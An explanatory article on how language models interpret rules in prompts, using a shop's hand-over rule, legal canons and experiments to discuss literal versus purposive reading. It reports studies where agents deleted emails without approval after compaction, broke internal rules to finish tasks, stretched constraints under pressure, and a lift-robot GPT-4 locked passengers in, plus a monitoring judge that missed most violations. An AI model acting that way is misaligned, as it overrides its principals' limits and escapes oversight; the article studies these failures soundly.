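# How Well Rules in Prompts Cover Reworded and Unnamed Cases

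## What it means for a rule in a prompt to cover a case

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies that build products on such a model seldom retrain it, and instead steer it with a *prompt*, the text the model receives before it answers. In a chat product, the prompt is a list of messages, each with a role that marks where it came from. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, distinguishes messages from OpenAI, the developer of an application, the user, the model, and tools such as a web browser.

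The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before any user message. It can be a single sentence. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, gives an example that makes the model a coding assistant specialising in Python. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial prompts of thousands of words. Much of a long system prompt consists of rules.

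### Trigger and action

A rule pairs a *trigger*, the condition that must hold for the rule to apply, with an *action*, what the model should then do or avoid. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, write the general form as "if P(x) then A else B". The model has to test whether the condition P holds for the input x, then give A if it does and B if it doesn't. It can go wrong at either step. Their rules were toy examples (if the number is greater than 5, output "dog", otherwise "cat"), but many commercial instructions have the same form.

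Developers need such rules most for conditions that come up only occasionally. Yang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that should mention visas only when the trip is international. They left various requirements out of their prompts and checked whether Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini would meet them anyway. The models did so at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases, but in only 22.9% for conditional requirements like the one about visas. Stronger models met unstated requirements more often, so the gap may have narrowed since, but developers still have good reason to write down the special cases they care about.

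Some rules call for an action when something happens, and others forbid a kind of output. The system prompt of Claude Fable 5.1, which Willison (2026) compared with its predecessor in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, contains both. If a person asks about illegal drugs, the model should pass on life-saving information such as the signs of an overdose. This rule is triggered by what the user sends. The prompt also forbids the model to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books. That rule is triggered by what the model is about to write, so it holds at every turn, whatever the user brings up.

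The two sorts of rule also differ in how visible their failures are. A model that breaks the lyrics rule leaves the lyrics in the transcript, where a search may find them, but one that misses its cue to act leaves only an ordinary-looking reply. Many instructions combine both sorts of rule. In an example from OpenAI's document, the assistant for an invented store, Acme, must not bring up other stores unprompted and, if a customer asks about them, must steer the conversation back to Acme's products.

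### The shop's rule

Suppose another shop's developer writes this rule into the system prompt of its chat assistant: "If the customer mentions a refund, a chargeback or a cancellation, pass the conversation to a human." (In a chargeback, the customer's bank reverses a card payment.) The developer wants the rule to cover every attempt to undo or reclaim a payment. That wider class is the rule's *intended scope*, meaning all the cases its author wants it to govern, whether or not the text names them. Four messages show how a rule's text and its intended scope can differ.

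| Customer's message | Kind of case | Within the intended scope? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want a refund" | Named case | Yes | Hand over |
| "I want my money back" | Paraphrased case: a named case in other words | Yes | Hand over |
| "You billed me twice" | Unnamed case: a different case that the author also meant | Yes | Hand over |
| "Your refund page has a typo" | Near miss: resembles a named case | No | Answer as usual |

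A literal reading, which applies a rule only to what its words state, gets the last two rows wrong. It misses the customer who complains of a double charge, because that customer uses none of the three nouns, and it wrongly includes the customer who spotted a typo, because that message technically mentions a refund. Whether a rule covers a case therefore depends on whether the model behaves as the rule's author intended, and the text is only the means of conveying that intention to the model.

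OpenAI asks its models to weigh the intent of an instruction as well as its literal wording. In one of its examples, a recipe app's assistant declines to report the sports news, although the developer never mentioned sports. The company acknowledges that its models do not fully meet this target. Better wording would not cover every case either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case.

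Even the person who writes a rule may not have decided what it means. The shop's developer may never have considered whether a customer who asks to swap a large order for a smaller one is trying to reclaim part of a payment. Until someone decides, there is no fact about whether the assistant handled the message correctly.

### Coverage and over-application

Once the author has sorted cases into those inside the scope and those outside it, two rates describe how the model treats the rule:

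coverage = P(rule applied | case in intended scope)

over-application = P(rule applied | case outside intended scope)

The vertical bar means "given that". Coverage is how often the model applies the rule in cases where it should, and over-application is how often it applies the rule in cases where it shouldn't.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 messages in a day, 100 of them about undoing a payment. The assistant hands over 70 of those 100, so coverage is 0.70, and 18 of the other 900, so over-application is 0.02. To catch the 30 it missed, the developer adds the line "If in doubt, hand over". If the assistant then hands over 95 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, coverage rises to 0.95 and over-application to 0.20. Staff get 25 more conversations that they wanted and 162 more that they did not. A line such as "Hand over only when the customer expressly demands it" would lower both rates. An assistant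 that hands over every message scores 1 on both measures, and one that hands over none scores 0 on both. The second assistant still makes the right decision on 900 of the 1,000 messages, so plain accuracy is a poor guide when the cases that matter are rare.

Anthropic's guide describes the same trade-off. Developers had written emphatic prompts because earlier models used their tools too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so those prompts could make them use tools too often. Anthropic advises softening "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when...", and warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes overuse.

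Measurements across models show that the two rates can be far apart. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which a user mentions something in passing, such as a cello in the trunk of the taxi, and much later says they have arrived. The model should then remind them about the cello. In the contrasting version, something in between has removed the risk, and the model should stay silent. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort gave the reminder in 98% of the plain cases that called for one, but correctly stayed silent in only 44% of the contrasting ones, an over-application rate of about 0.56. GPT-4o gave the reminder in 63% of the plain cases and correctly stayed silent in 83% of the contrasting ones. These conversations contain facts and personal policies more often than written rules, so the exact figures do not apply to system prompts.

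Higher coverage doesn't always bring more false alarms, though. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 had 90% coverage and a 43% false alarm rate on the same test. Turning reasoning on raised coverage by eight points without increasing false alarms. Making a model more willing to act raises both rates, but helping it tell the cases apart can improve one without worsening the other.

Near misses are a good test of whether a model tells cases apart. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) put artificial rules in prompts, such as one that any medical note with the code word "saffron" counts as urgent. Models were correct 91 to 100% of the time on decoy code words and near-synonyms, but only 28 to 31% of the time on longer words that contain the code word, such as "velvetwood" for "velvet". Whether the answers marked wrong are really errors depends on what the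 developer intended, since a developer who wanted to catch every string containing "velvet" would count them as good coverage.

When a rule has an exception, a model that misses the exception applies the rule too widely. The lyrics rule in Claude's prompt exempts songs and poems first published before 1929, so a model that refuses to recite a Keats ode is over-applying the ban. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested documented exceptions to professional rules. It separates an "under-trigger", where the exception holds but the model follows the default rule, from an "over-trigger", where the model invokes an exception whose conditions aren't met. Under-triggers occurred in 3.5% of the relevant responses and over-triggers in 1.3%, so models applied the default rule too widely more often than too narrowly.

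Coverage depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model and the wording. If 90 of the shop's 100 relevant customers write the word "refund", a model that reacts only to that word scores 0.90. The same model would score close to zero in a shop whose customers mostly complain of double charges. A single overall score can hide a complete failure on unnamed cases, which measuring each type of case separately would reveal.

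### Misses with other causes

Suppose the assistant answers "You billed me twice" with an apology and a link to the invoices. This reply could have several causes. The natural explanation is that the model did not treat a double charge as a case the rule covers. That is a failure of coverage, and stating the trigger better might fix it. The model could also have failed to retain the rule, followed another instruction that outranks it, or identified the case correctly and still not followed the rule.

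Forgetting happens mostly in long conversations. When the text approaches the limit of what a model can take in, many applications replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent (a model that can use tools) to suggest emails for deletion, but told it not to act until they approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Compaction seems especially likely to drop rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real user sessions, instructions on how to work and what to leave alone were dropped six times more often than specifications of what to build. A system prompt isn't affected if the application sends it whole with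 every request.

You can check whether a model has forgotten a rule by asking for it. Zhang and colleagues did the equivalent by ending the same conversations with questions such as where the cello was. Leading models answered about 98% of these correctly in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, while their unprompted reminders fell sharply, so they still had the information but did not act on it.

A model that doesn't follow a rule may be behaving as its makers intend if another instruction outranks that rule. OpenAI's models should put OpenAI's own rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's, and when two messages of equal authority conflict, they should follow the later one. If a later developer message forbids transfers outside opening hours, an assistant that doesn't transfer a midnight complaint about double billing has followed its instructions. If a customer writes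 "don't put me through to anyone", the transfer should still go ahead under this ordering, because the customer has less authority than the developer.

Disobedience is harder to establish. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with strict constraints, then pressed them turn after turn to make their proposals more novel or elaborate. The models restated the constraints almost perfectly when asked. Yet the share of runs in which the final proposal stretched or broke a constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Most of these proposals stretched a constraint rather than breaking it outright. This pattern, which Kruthof calls "knows-but-violates", rules out forgetting but doesn't show that the models noticed the conflict. A shop assistant could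 recite the refund rule word for word and still not see that it covers a double charge.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing recognition. It tested 12 open models in simulated offices where finishing the task meant breaking a rule in an internal document. The work tools showed which items the rule protected, such as a payment that still lacked its second signature. When told to keep going until the job was done, the models broke such rules in 43.6% of runs. In 87 of the 98 violations that the researchers examined, the model had written the rule down before it acted, and it usually gave the user's goal as its reason for overriding the rule. Rewording the trigger would do little in such cases. When the user stated the same rule in the task itself, violations fell to 8.5%.

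The shop's developer can easily narrow down the cause by rerunning the conversation with "I want a refund" in place of "You billed me twice". If the assistant now hands over, the rule is still in its context, nothing outranks it at that point and the model follows it, so the original miss was most likely a failure of coverage.

### Safety limits and monitors

Some prompts contain rules with more at stake than a double charge going to the wrong desk. When Anthropic assessed its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, it found that they had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room to improve on child safety. It addressed these problems largely by updating the system prompt of its chat product. A rule about suicide and self-harm has to cover a person who writes only that their family would be better off without them, but it shouldn't apply to a student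 writing an essay on *Hamlet*.

Prompts also tell monitoring models what to flag in the work of other models. The automated judge in Kruthof's study did a similar job. Human raters found at least one broken constraint in 30 of 109 proposals. If a score of 2 or less out of 4 counts as a flag, the judge flagged 5 of those 30 and 2 of the other 79, for a coverage of 0.17 and an over-application of 0.03. The judge may have noticed problems in some of the 25 proposals it missed but scored them leniently. Either way, a supervisor who reviewed only the flagged proposals would have found five of the seven flags justified and would not have learned that 25 more proposals broke constraints.

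## How models read a rule that lists examples

Nothing in the shop's rule shows that a refund, a chargeback and a cancellation are only examples of what the developer meant. Another developer could have written the same sentence for a shop whose staff handle only those three matters and whose assistant handles everything else, including double charges. A model that receives "You billed me twice" and answers the customer itself is following one of two reasonable readings, and that reading would be right for the second shop.

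Judges face the same choice when a statute contains a list, and lawyers have names for the ways of resolving it.

### Two legal canons

Canons of construction are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. One of them, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, means that to express one thing is to exclude another. If a legislature lists several items and omits a comparable one, a judge who applies this canon infers the omission was deliberate. Under this canon, the shop's rule covers only the three nouns it lists. A double charge is an obvious thing to name, and the developer did not name it, so the assistant should keep the conversation.

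The inference depends on the assumption that the drafter thought about the missing item. The US Supreme Court held in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003) that the canon applies only where the listed items form an associated group or series, so that a reader can infer that the omission was a choice rather than an oversight. A refund, a chargeback and a cancellation look like such a series. But legislatures debate their lists, while a developer may have typed the first three words that came to mind. The model can't tell from the sentence whether the omission was deliberate.

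Under the principle of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), when a list ends in a general term, judges take that term to cover only unlisted things of the same kind as the listed ones. Lawyers often illustrate it with *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), about a man who had transported a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits that last description, but the Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply to aeroplanes because its words bring to mind vehicles that move on land.

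This canon applies only when a list includes a general term, and the shop's rule has none. Suppose the developer adds "or anything similar". A question about opening hours still falls outside the rule, but a reader who follows the canon has to choose among several kinds that the listed examples share. Refunds, chargebacks and cancellations are all attempts to undo a payment, and on that description the rule covers the double charge. They also all cost the shop money, and on that description a request for a discount would go to staff too. They are also all ways of backing out of a purchase, and that description excludes the double charge, because that customer wants to keep the goods and pay for them once.

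### From "these" to "only these"

People draw the excluding inference in ordinary conversation too. If you ask a friend which films she saw at a festival and she names two, you conclude that she saw only two, although she never said so. The philosopher Paul Grice's standard explanation, from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), is that listeners assume a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the exchange needs. Your friend knew whether she had seen a third film, and it would have been relevant, so she would have named it if she had. She can easily cancel the conclusion by adding "and a couple of others".

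People make a similar inference from conditional sentences. In *On Invited Inferences* (1971), the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky discussed the promise "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Logically, the promise leaves open what happens if you don't mow the lawn, but most people take it to mean that you won't get the money. Geis and Zwicky called reading "if" as "if and only if" *conditional perfection*.

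The shop's rule invites both inferences because it is a conditional whose trigger is a list. A reader who draws them ends up with two instructions, to hand over customers who mention these three things and not to hand over anyone else. The developer wrote only the first, but a reader who inferred the second would think they were obeying the rule by not handing over the double-charged customer.

By Grice's reasoning, the inference holds only if the speaker had all the relevant cases in mind. It is fair to assume this of your friend and her films, but not of a developer who has never thought about double charges. A reader who knows how people write prompts would therefore draw only a weak inference, probably weaker for a hasty two-line prompt than for a long one that spells out its exclusions elsewhere.

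### Words that reach too far or not far enough

The canons and the inference concern what the author meant by the words. A separate difficulty arises when the words are clear but do not match the rule's purpose. In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is doubtful whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a penumbra of debatable cases, where someone has to judge whether the rule applies because the words alone are not enough.

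Lon Fuller replied in the same year that a rule's purpose matters even in its core cases. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. The customer who reports a typo on the refund page is a similar case.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some further purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs, for example, because they often bother diners. The ban is *over-inclusive* where it excludes something harmless, such as a placid guide dog, and *under-inclusive* where it allows some other nuisance. Almost any rule will be both, because its author has picked a feature that usually but not always coincides with what matters.

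The word "refund" is such a feature, because customers who use it mostly want their money back. If a model sticks to the word, it will over-apply the rule to customers who say "refund" but don't want one, and miss customers who ask for their money back in other words. Adding more nouns to the rule reduces the misses but increases over-application, because each new noun also appears in harmless messages.

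### What developers report about their models

According to Anthropic's customer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model interprets prompts literally. It does not silently generalise an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that nobody made. This tendency is stronger at lower "effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks. Anthropic advises customers who want an instruction to apply broadly to state its scope, for example by asking for a format in "every section, not just the first one".

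OpenAI lists the same trait as an improvement in *Using GPT-5.5*, which describes a model that interprets prompts in "a literal and thorough manner" and so lets developers give specific, descriptive instructions. OpenAI also warns against using words like "always", "never", "must" and "only" unnecessarily. It recommends keeping them for true invariants, such as safety rules, and using decision rules for matters of judgement. If the shop's developer writes "only" before the three nouns, perhaps just for emphasis, the word turns the exclusion that a bare list suggests into an explicit order.

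Code review is the clearest practical case. Developers often tell a reviewing model to "only report high-severity issues" or not to nitpick. Earlier Claude models followed such instructions loosely. Anthropic explains that Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but then leave out those it judges to be below the stated bar. A larger share of its reports is correct, but it can report a smaller share of the real bugs, so a developer who compares scores may wrongly conclude that the new model is worse at finding them. Anthropic recommends asking for every finding, with its severity and the model's confidence, and filtering afterwards. If the model must filter for itself, the prompt should give it a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result.

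Models have not become steadily more literal with each release. Anthropic's *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6* says that a few clear examples are enough, since that model picks up patterns from fewer of them and can generalise. The warning that Opus 4.8 doesn't generalise silently came later. Both statements can be true, because continuing a pattern shown in the prompt is a different task from extending an instruction to something it leaves out. The two tasks are harder to separate when a rule lists examples, because the developer thinks of the three nouns as a pattern while the model may treat them as an instruction.

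The next model in the line, Opus 5, can be literal in one respect and free in another. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, it may also take "only report high-severity issues" literally and report less. Yet it can expand a task by adding steps that nobody requested or applying its own view of what the task should be. A developer who knows only that Opus 5 is "literal" would not expect it to expand the task.

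Anthropic's overview of its current models lists literal instruction following as a notable trait of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not of the newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The entries for the newer two mostly record differences from earlier models, so the trait may have faded or may simply have carried over. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests that it has faded, because it claims that a brief instruction can now replace a list of named behaviours. But Anthropic still tells users of all its current models to ask explicitly if they want more than the task strictly requires, and says that a user who asks "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if they wanted the changes made.

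These descriptions come from the companies that know the models best, but neither company reports how often its model applies a rule only to the listed items. Anthropic also asks developers to treat any technique that names a model as measured only on that model, and to test it before using it on another. The same caution makes sense for claims about how literally a model reads rules.

### The case for literal reading

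Reading a rule literally can be an advantage. Anthropic says the literalness of Opus 4.8 makes it more precise and less prone to thrashing about, and recommends it for carefully tuned prompts, structured data extraction and pipelines that need predictable behaviour. Suppose an accounts department has a model copy the invoice number, date and total from each invoice into a three-column spreadsheet. The list of fields is complete, so if the model also copies the due date because it is also a date, the import fails.

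Predictability also makes errors easier to repair. When a literal assistant mishandles a double charge, the shop's developer can see that the rule doesn't mention double charges and add them. If the assistant works from its own idea of the rule's purpose, the developer first has to find out what that idea was, and the next version of the model may have a different one. Schauer defended rules on related grounds, arguing that someone who sets aside a rule's wording whenever its purpose seems to call for it is no longer constrained by the rule, and whoever wrote it can no longer settle questions in advance. A model that is open to arguments about purpose is presumably also open to a customer who argues that the rule can't have been meant for people like them.

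He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case in which GPT-4 read a rule against allowing harm more broadly than most people who write such a rule would intend. They told GPT-4 that it was a robot operating a lift, bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly outbreak and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and lock them in for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good.

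The same researchers measured how much models disagree when they aren't told how to interpret a rule. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude and had five open models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree on more than 85%.

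They then took the five most disputed rules and added a reading strategy to the prompt. Two of the twelve strategies were general, one narrow and one broad, and ten came from more specific legal canons. He and colleagues measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of models that return verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. For each of the five rules, average entropy was highest or close to highest when the prompt contained no strategy. Many of the strategies helped with some rules, but only a few helped with others, including the one about humanity's benefit.

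So a developer can make models more predictable by telling them how to read a rule, and the reading doesn't have to be narrow. The size of the gain on ordinary rules is less certain, because the researchers chose the rules that models disagreed on most. The score also measures whether models agree with each other, not with the rule's author, so five assistants that all keep the double-charged customer would get a perfect score of zero even if the author wanted something else.

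For the shop, the weakness of literal reading is that the developer has to complete the list and may not know it is incomplete. Literal reading also still requires judgement, because the model has to decide whether "I want my money back" counts as mentioning a refund.

### Experiments on wording and purpose

He and colleagues also tested whether models read rules narrowly or broadly by default. Each model judged the same conversations with a narrow strategy, with a broad one and with none. Where the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one the model's default verdict matched. Across all 56 rules, all five models leaned towards the broad reading. Among all twelve strategies, the default verdicts matched the expansive ones best and restrictive ones such as "omitted case" least. The "omitted case" strategy derives from the canon that judges should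 not supply what a text leaves out, which is closely related to *expressio unius*.

Differences in the models and rules may explain why this result doesn't match what Anthropic and OpenAI report. The panel consisted of older open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and the rules were far more abstract than the shop's. There is hardly a literal way to read "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security", so a broad reading may have been the only natural one.

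One of the 56 rules resembles the shop's rule but adds a general term. It requires a response to "be ethical and moral, avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm". Most of the models tended to read it narrowly, though they generally read rules broadly. The listed examples may have narrowed the general term, as under *ejusdem generis*, but the results can't establish that. The broad reading dominated completely on the rule that lists life, liberty and personal security, and the two rules differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the list.

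Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, separated a rule's wording from its purpose. They used four rules: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes indoors and no shooting of wild animals. For each rule they wrote four cases, in which a person's conduct broke only the wording, only the purpose, both or neither. The dog rule came with the explanation that management wanted to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. The cases for this rule closely resemble messages that the shop might receive.

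| Fits the words? | Fits the purpose? | Restaurant: "Dogs are forbidden" | Shop: refund, chargeback or cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Vicky brings her noisy dog | "I want a refund" |
| Yes | No | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog | "Your refund page has a typo" |
| No | Yes | Paula brings a squawking parrot | "You billed me twice" |
| No | No | Josh takes a friend to lunch | "When do you open?" |

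In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Some saw cases that earlier researchers had published, and others saw new ones written after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised human answers to them. Wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings. On the published cases, violating the rule's wording raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and violating its purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.6. On the new cases the two effects were nearly equal, at 2.6 to 3.5 points for wording and 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose.

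The researchers had designed the two sets to match and had not expected a difference. People also gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases. Nunes and colleagues take the shared shift as a sign that models share people's concept of a rule, including distinctions that are hard to put into words. The shift is also a problem for anyone who writes prompts, because a model can weigh words and purpose quite differently in two sets of cases that look equivalent to the people who wrote them.

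A second experiment repeated the test on newer and smaller models, with four system prompts and with the rating scale reversed. Both effects appeared in every variation, and the wording always had the larger effect. The models' average ratings remained close to people's, with a median correlation of about 0.91.

Ratings don't show how often a model would get a case wrong, but another of the experiments used yes-or-no answers. Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 89 to 98% of cases that broke only the rule's wording, like the service dog, and in 18 to 24% of those that broke only its purpose, like the parrot. Gemini 1.5 Pro's figures were closer together, at 54 to 70% and 46 to 49%. If such rules were meant to be applied according to their purpose, Claude 3 Opus would have covered about a fifth of the unnamed cases while applying the rule to nearly all of the harmless ones that fit its wording.

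The lower and higher figures in each range come from two versions of the prompt. One told the model it had four seconds to answer, and the other told it to reflect for fifteen. Neither could change how long the model computed, since it produced a single number either way. Gemini and Claude still became more literal about wording-only cases when told to reflect, as people do when they have to wait. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no such change.

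Both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. The last experiment tested five models available in July 2026: GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which their developers describe as literal, and GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B. The rule's purpose still affected the verdicts of all five. Models described as literal can therefore still take purpose into account, at least when they judge a single case.

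This experiment also varied the models' actual reasoning effort. This made no detectable difference for GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Sonnet 5, the estimated effect of breaking the rule's wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. This fits Anthropic's remark that Opus 4.8 is most literal at lower effort, but the change is small. A shop whose assistant runs on Sonnet 5 might get it to apply rules slightly beyond their literal wording by raising the effort setting, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

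Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 US federal judges on a single dispute. A passenger badly injured in a car accident had suffered $750,000 in non-economic damages, and the court had to decide whether to apply the law of Nebraska or that of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000. In one version, the court sat in Wyoming, which has a strict rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. In the other, it sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Precedents in the file suggested that this was the state where both parties lived.

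GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 52% of their decisions. The judges seemed reluctant to apply the cap. They applied it in 31% of their cases, although the law required it in 46%. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, and older models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, perhaps because it treated the parties' home state as the right answer regardless of the law it was given.

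This experiment set the law against a judge's sense of justice, which is different from the rule's purpose. It shows that the strongest models follow a stated rule when fairness might favor a different outcome. It gives less evidence about whether they would follow a rule's wording when doing so defeated its purpose. Posner and Saran also doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, since a standard allows discretion and some judges may have used it properly. GPT-5 never used that discretion in its 100 South Dakota runs. A developer who replaces a list with a loose standard, such as "anything a human ought to deal with", may likewise get one fixed interpretation, which could differ from the developer's own.

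### Judging a case and acting on a rule

The experiments by Nunes and colleagues are good evidence that models can consider a rule's purpose when asked to judge a case. A shop assistant's situation differs in several ways.

First, the vignettes state the rule's purpose. Before the parrot comes up, the model reads that the restaurant's management wants to stop noisy pets. The shop's prompt lists three nouns without explanation, so its assistant would first have to work out what they have in common, and *ejusdem generis* leaves several competing answers open. A model could be excellent at applying a stated purpose but poor at inferring one from a list. The restaurant rule doesn't test that inference, since it names only one kind of animal and comes with its purpose stated.

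The question "did Paula break the rule?" also helps the model by presenting the rule and the case together and prompting a comparison. The assistant receives only a complaint about a bill and has to write a helpful reply, so it must think of the refund rule unprompted before its understanding of the rule can help. Models can be much better at answering a question about a fact than at raising that fact unprompted. Zhang and colleagues' models, for example, could say where the cello was when asked but often failed to mention it when the taxi arrived.

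A rule's purpose may play little part in a model's reasoning, even when the model is judging. Nunes and colleagues found that written reasoning from some of the 2026 models tended to stay with the text of the rule, even when only its purpose had been violated. Few of the traces acknowledged a purpose at all. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and the models often produced no trace. Still, the result would be expected if a model's sense of the rule's purpose influences its verdict without becoming a reason that it states and acts on.

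A model can also say that a rule covers a case without having to act on it. Handing over a customer interrupts the conversation and takes up a colleague's time, so a model that half agrees that the rule covers double charges may still answer by itself. Similarly, the code reviewer finds a minor bug but leaves it out of its report because the wording of its instructions discourages reporting it.

The shop's developer can find out which of these gaps matters by asking the model two questions, each in a new conversation. In the first, the developer provides the rule as written and asks whether it covers "You billed me twice". In the second, the developer asks the same thing but adds that the rule is meant to cover every attempt to undo or reclaim a payment. If the model answers yes only to the second question, the three nouns failed to convey the intended scope. If it answers yes to both, and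 the assistant still keeps the customer, the model can interpret the list as intended but doesn't apply that interpretation while doing another task.

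## How a model recognises that a rule applies

An assistant that understands the refund rule when asked about it can still fail to notice that it applies in a live conversation, where the rule may come thousands of words before a user's request for something else.

### From the rule to the reply

Four things have to go right for a model to follow a rule about handing customers over. The rule must be in the text the model receives. Something in the customer's message must make the rule influence the reply. The model must correctly judge whether the rule's condition is met. It must then hand the customer over, even though it could easily answer by itself. A model doesn't necessarily work through these steps in order, but any one of them can fail while the rest succeed.

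*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu et al., 2026) takes a similar division from the psychology of *prospective memory*, which means remembering to do something later. In its example, a user asks an agent to share some slides once someone has approved them. A later discussion of revisions may remind the agent of the request, but it should wait for the approval notice. The paper's system keeps a list of pending intentions and checks them against new events. On a benchmark of such delayed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 57% of the actions it should have taken without a memory system, 38% with a search tool that brought up related earlier text, and 25% with the list and checks. Its false alarm rates were 23%, 21% and 10% respectively. The three set-ups differ in several ways, but the figures suggest that an agent needs to judge when to act as well as find the right text.

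Models bring earlier text to bear on the present through an operation called *attention*. They process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and for each new token they compute how much to draw on every earlier one:

w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_m / √d)

Here q is a list of numbers computed from the current token, k_j is a similar list for the earlier token j, d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all tokens m so far. The better q matches k_j, the more the model draws on token j. The weights add up to 1, so other passages that match even a little reduce the weight on the rule. A large model repeats this calculation many times in each layer, with different learned ways of computing q and k.

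A repeated word is one of the easiest things for a model to match. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes parts of a model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what came after it. When a customer writes "refund", such a part can find the same word in the shop's rule, where the instruction to hand the conversation over follows a few words later.

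"I want a refund" is therefore the easy case. The word it shares with the rule leads the model to the rule and also shows that the trigger is met, so the model only has to act.

"I want my money back" shares no important word with the rule. But models also match text by meaning, and "money back" means nearly the same as "refund", so the link is probably almost as strong as if the word were shared. The model then has to classify the message as mentioning a refund even though the customer didn't use the word.

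A customer who writes "You billed me twice" hasn't said what they want. The message resembles the rule only after the model infers that they want one of the two payments returned, and a model can write a polite explanation of the invoices without making that inference. If it does make the inference, it still has to decide whether a rule that lists three things extends to a fourth. A model that reasons in writing before it replies has an advantage here, because it may write "the customer wants a refund for the second charge" and so supply the missing word "refund" itself.

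This is a simplified picture of what happens inside a model, and the experiments that follow test only the model's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it unprompted

Zhang and colleagues built their cello-in-the-taxi test to separate remembering something from acting on it. It has 1,265 tasks, made from 488 scenarios of five types:

- **State-Tracking:** The user leaves something in a risky state, such as a shared screen, and later goes to open their bank account.
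- **Temporal Grounding:** The user has to move cell samples to a centrifuge within 45 minutes, and sets off for lunch shortly before the time is up.
- **Logical Adherence:** The user resolves not to place any takeout order above 50 dollars, then asks for an 85-dollar sushi platter.
- **Attention Recovery:** The user breaks off from writing a performance review to help a cousin with a maths problem, and later reports that the problem is done.
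- **Safe Coding:** A developer disables an administrator check while debugging, and later asks to release the code.

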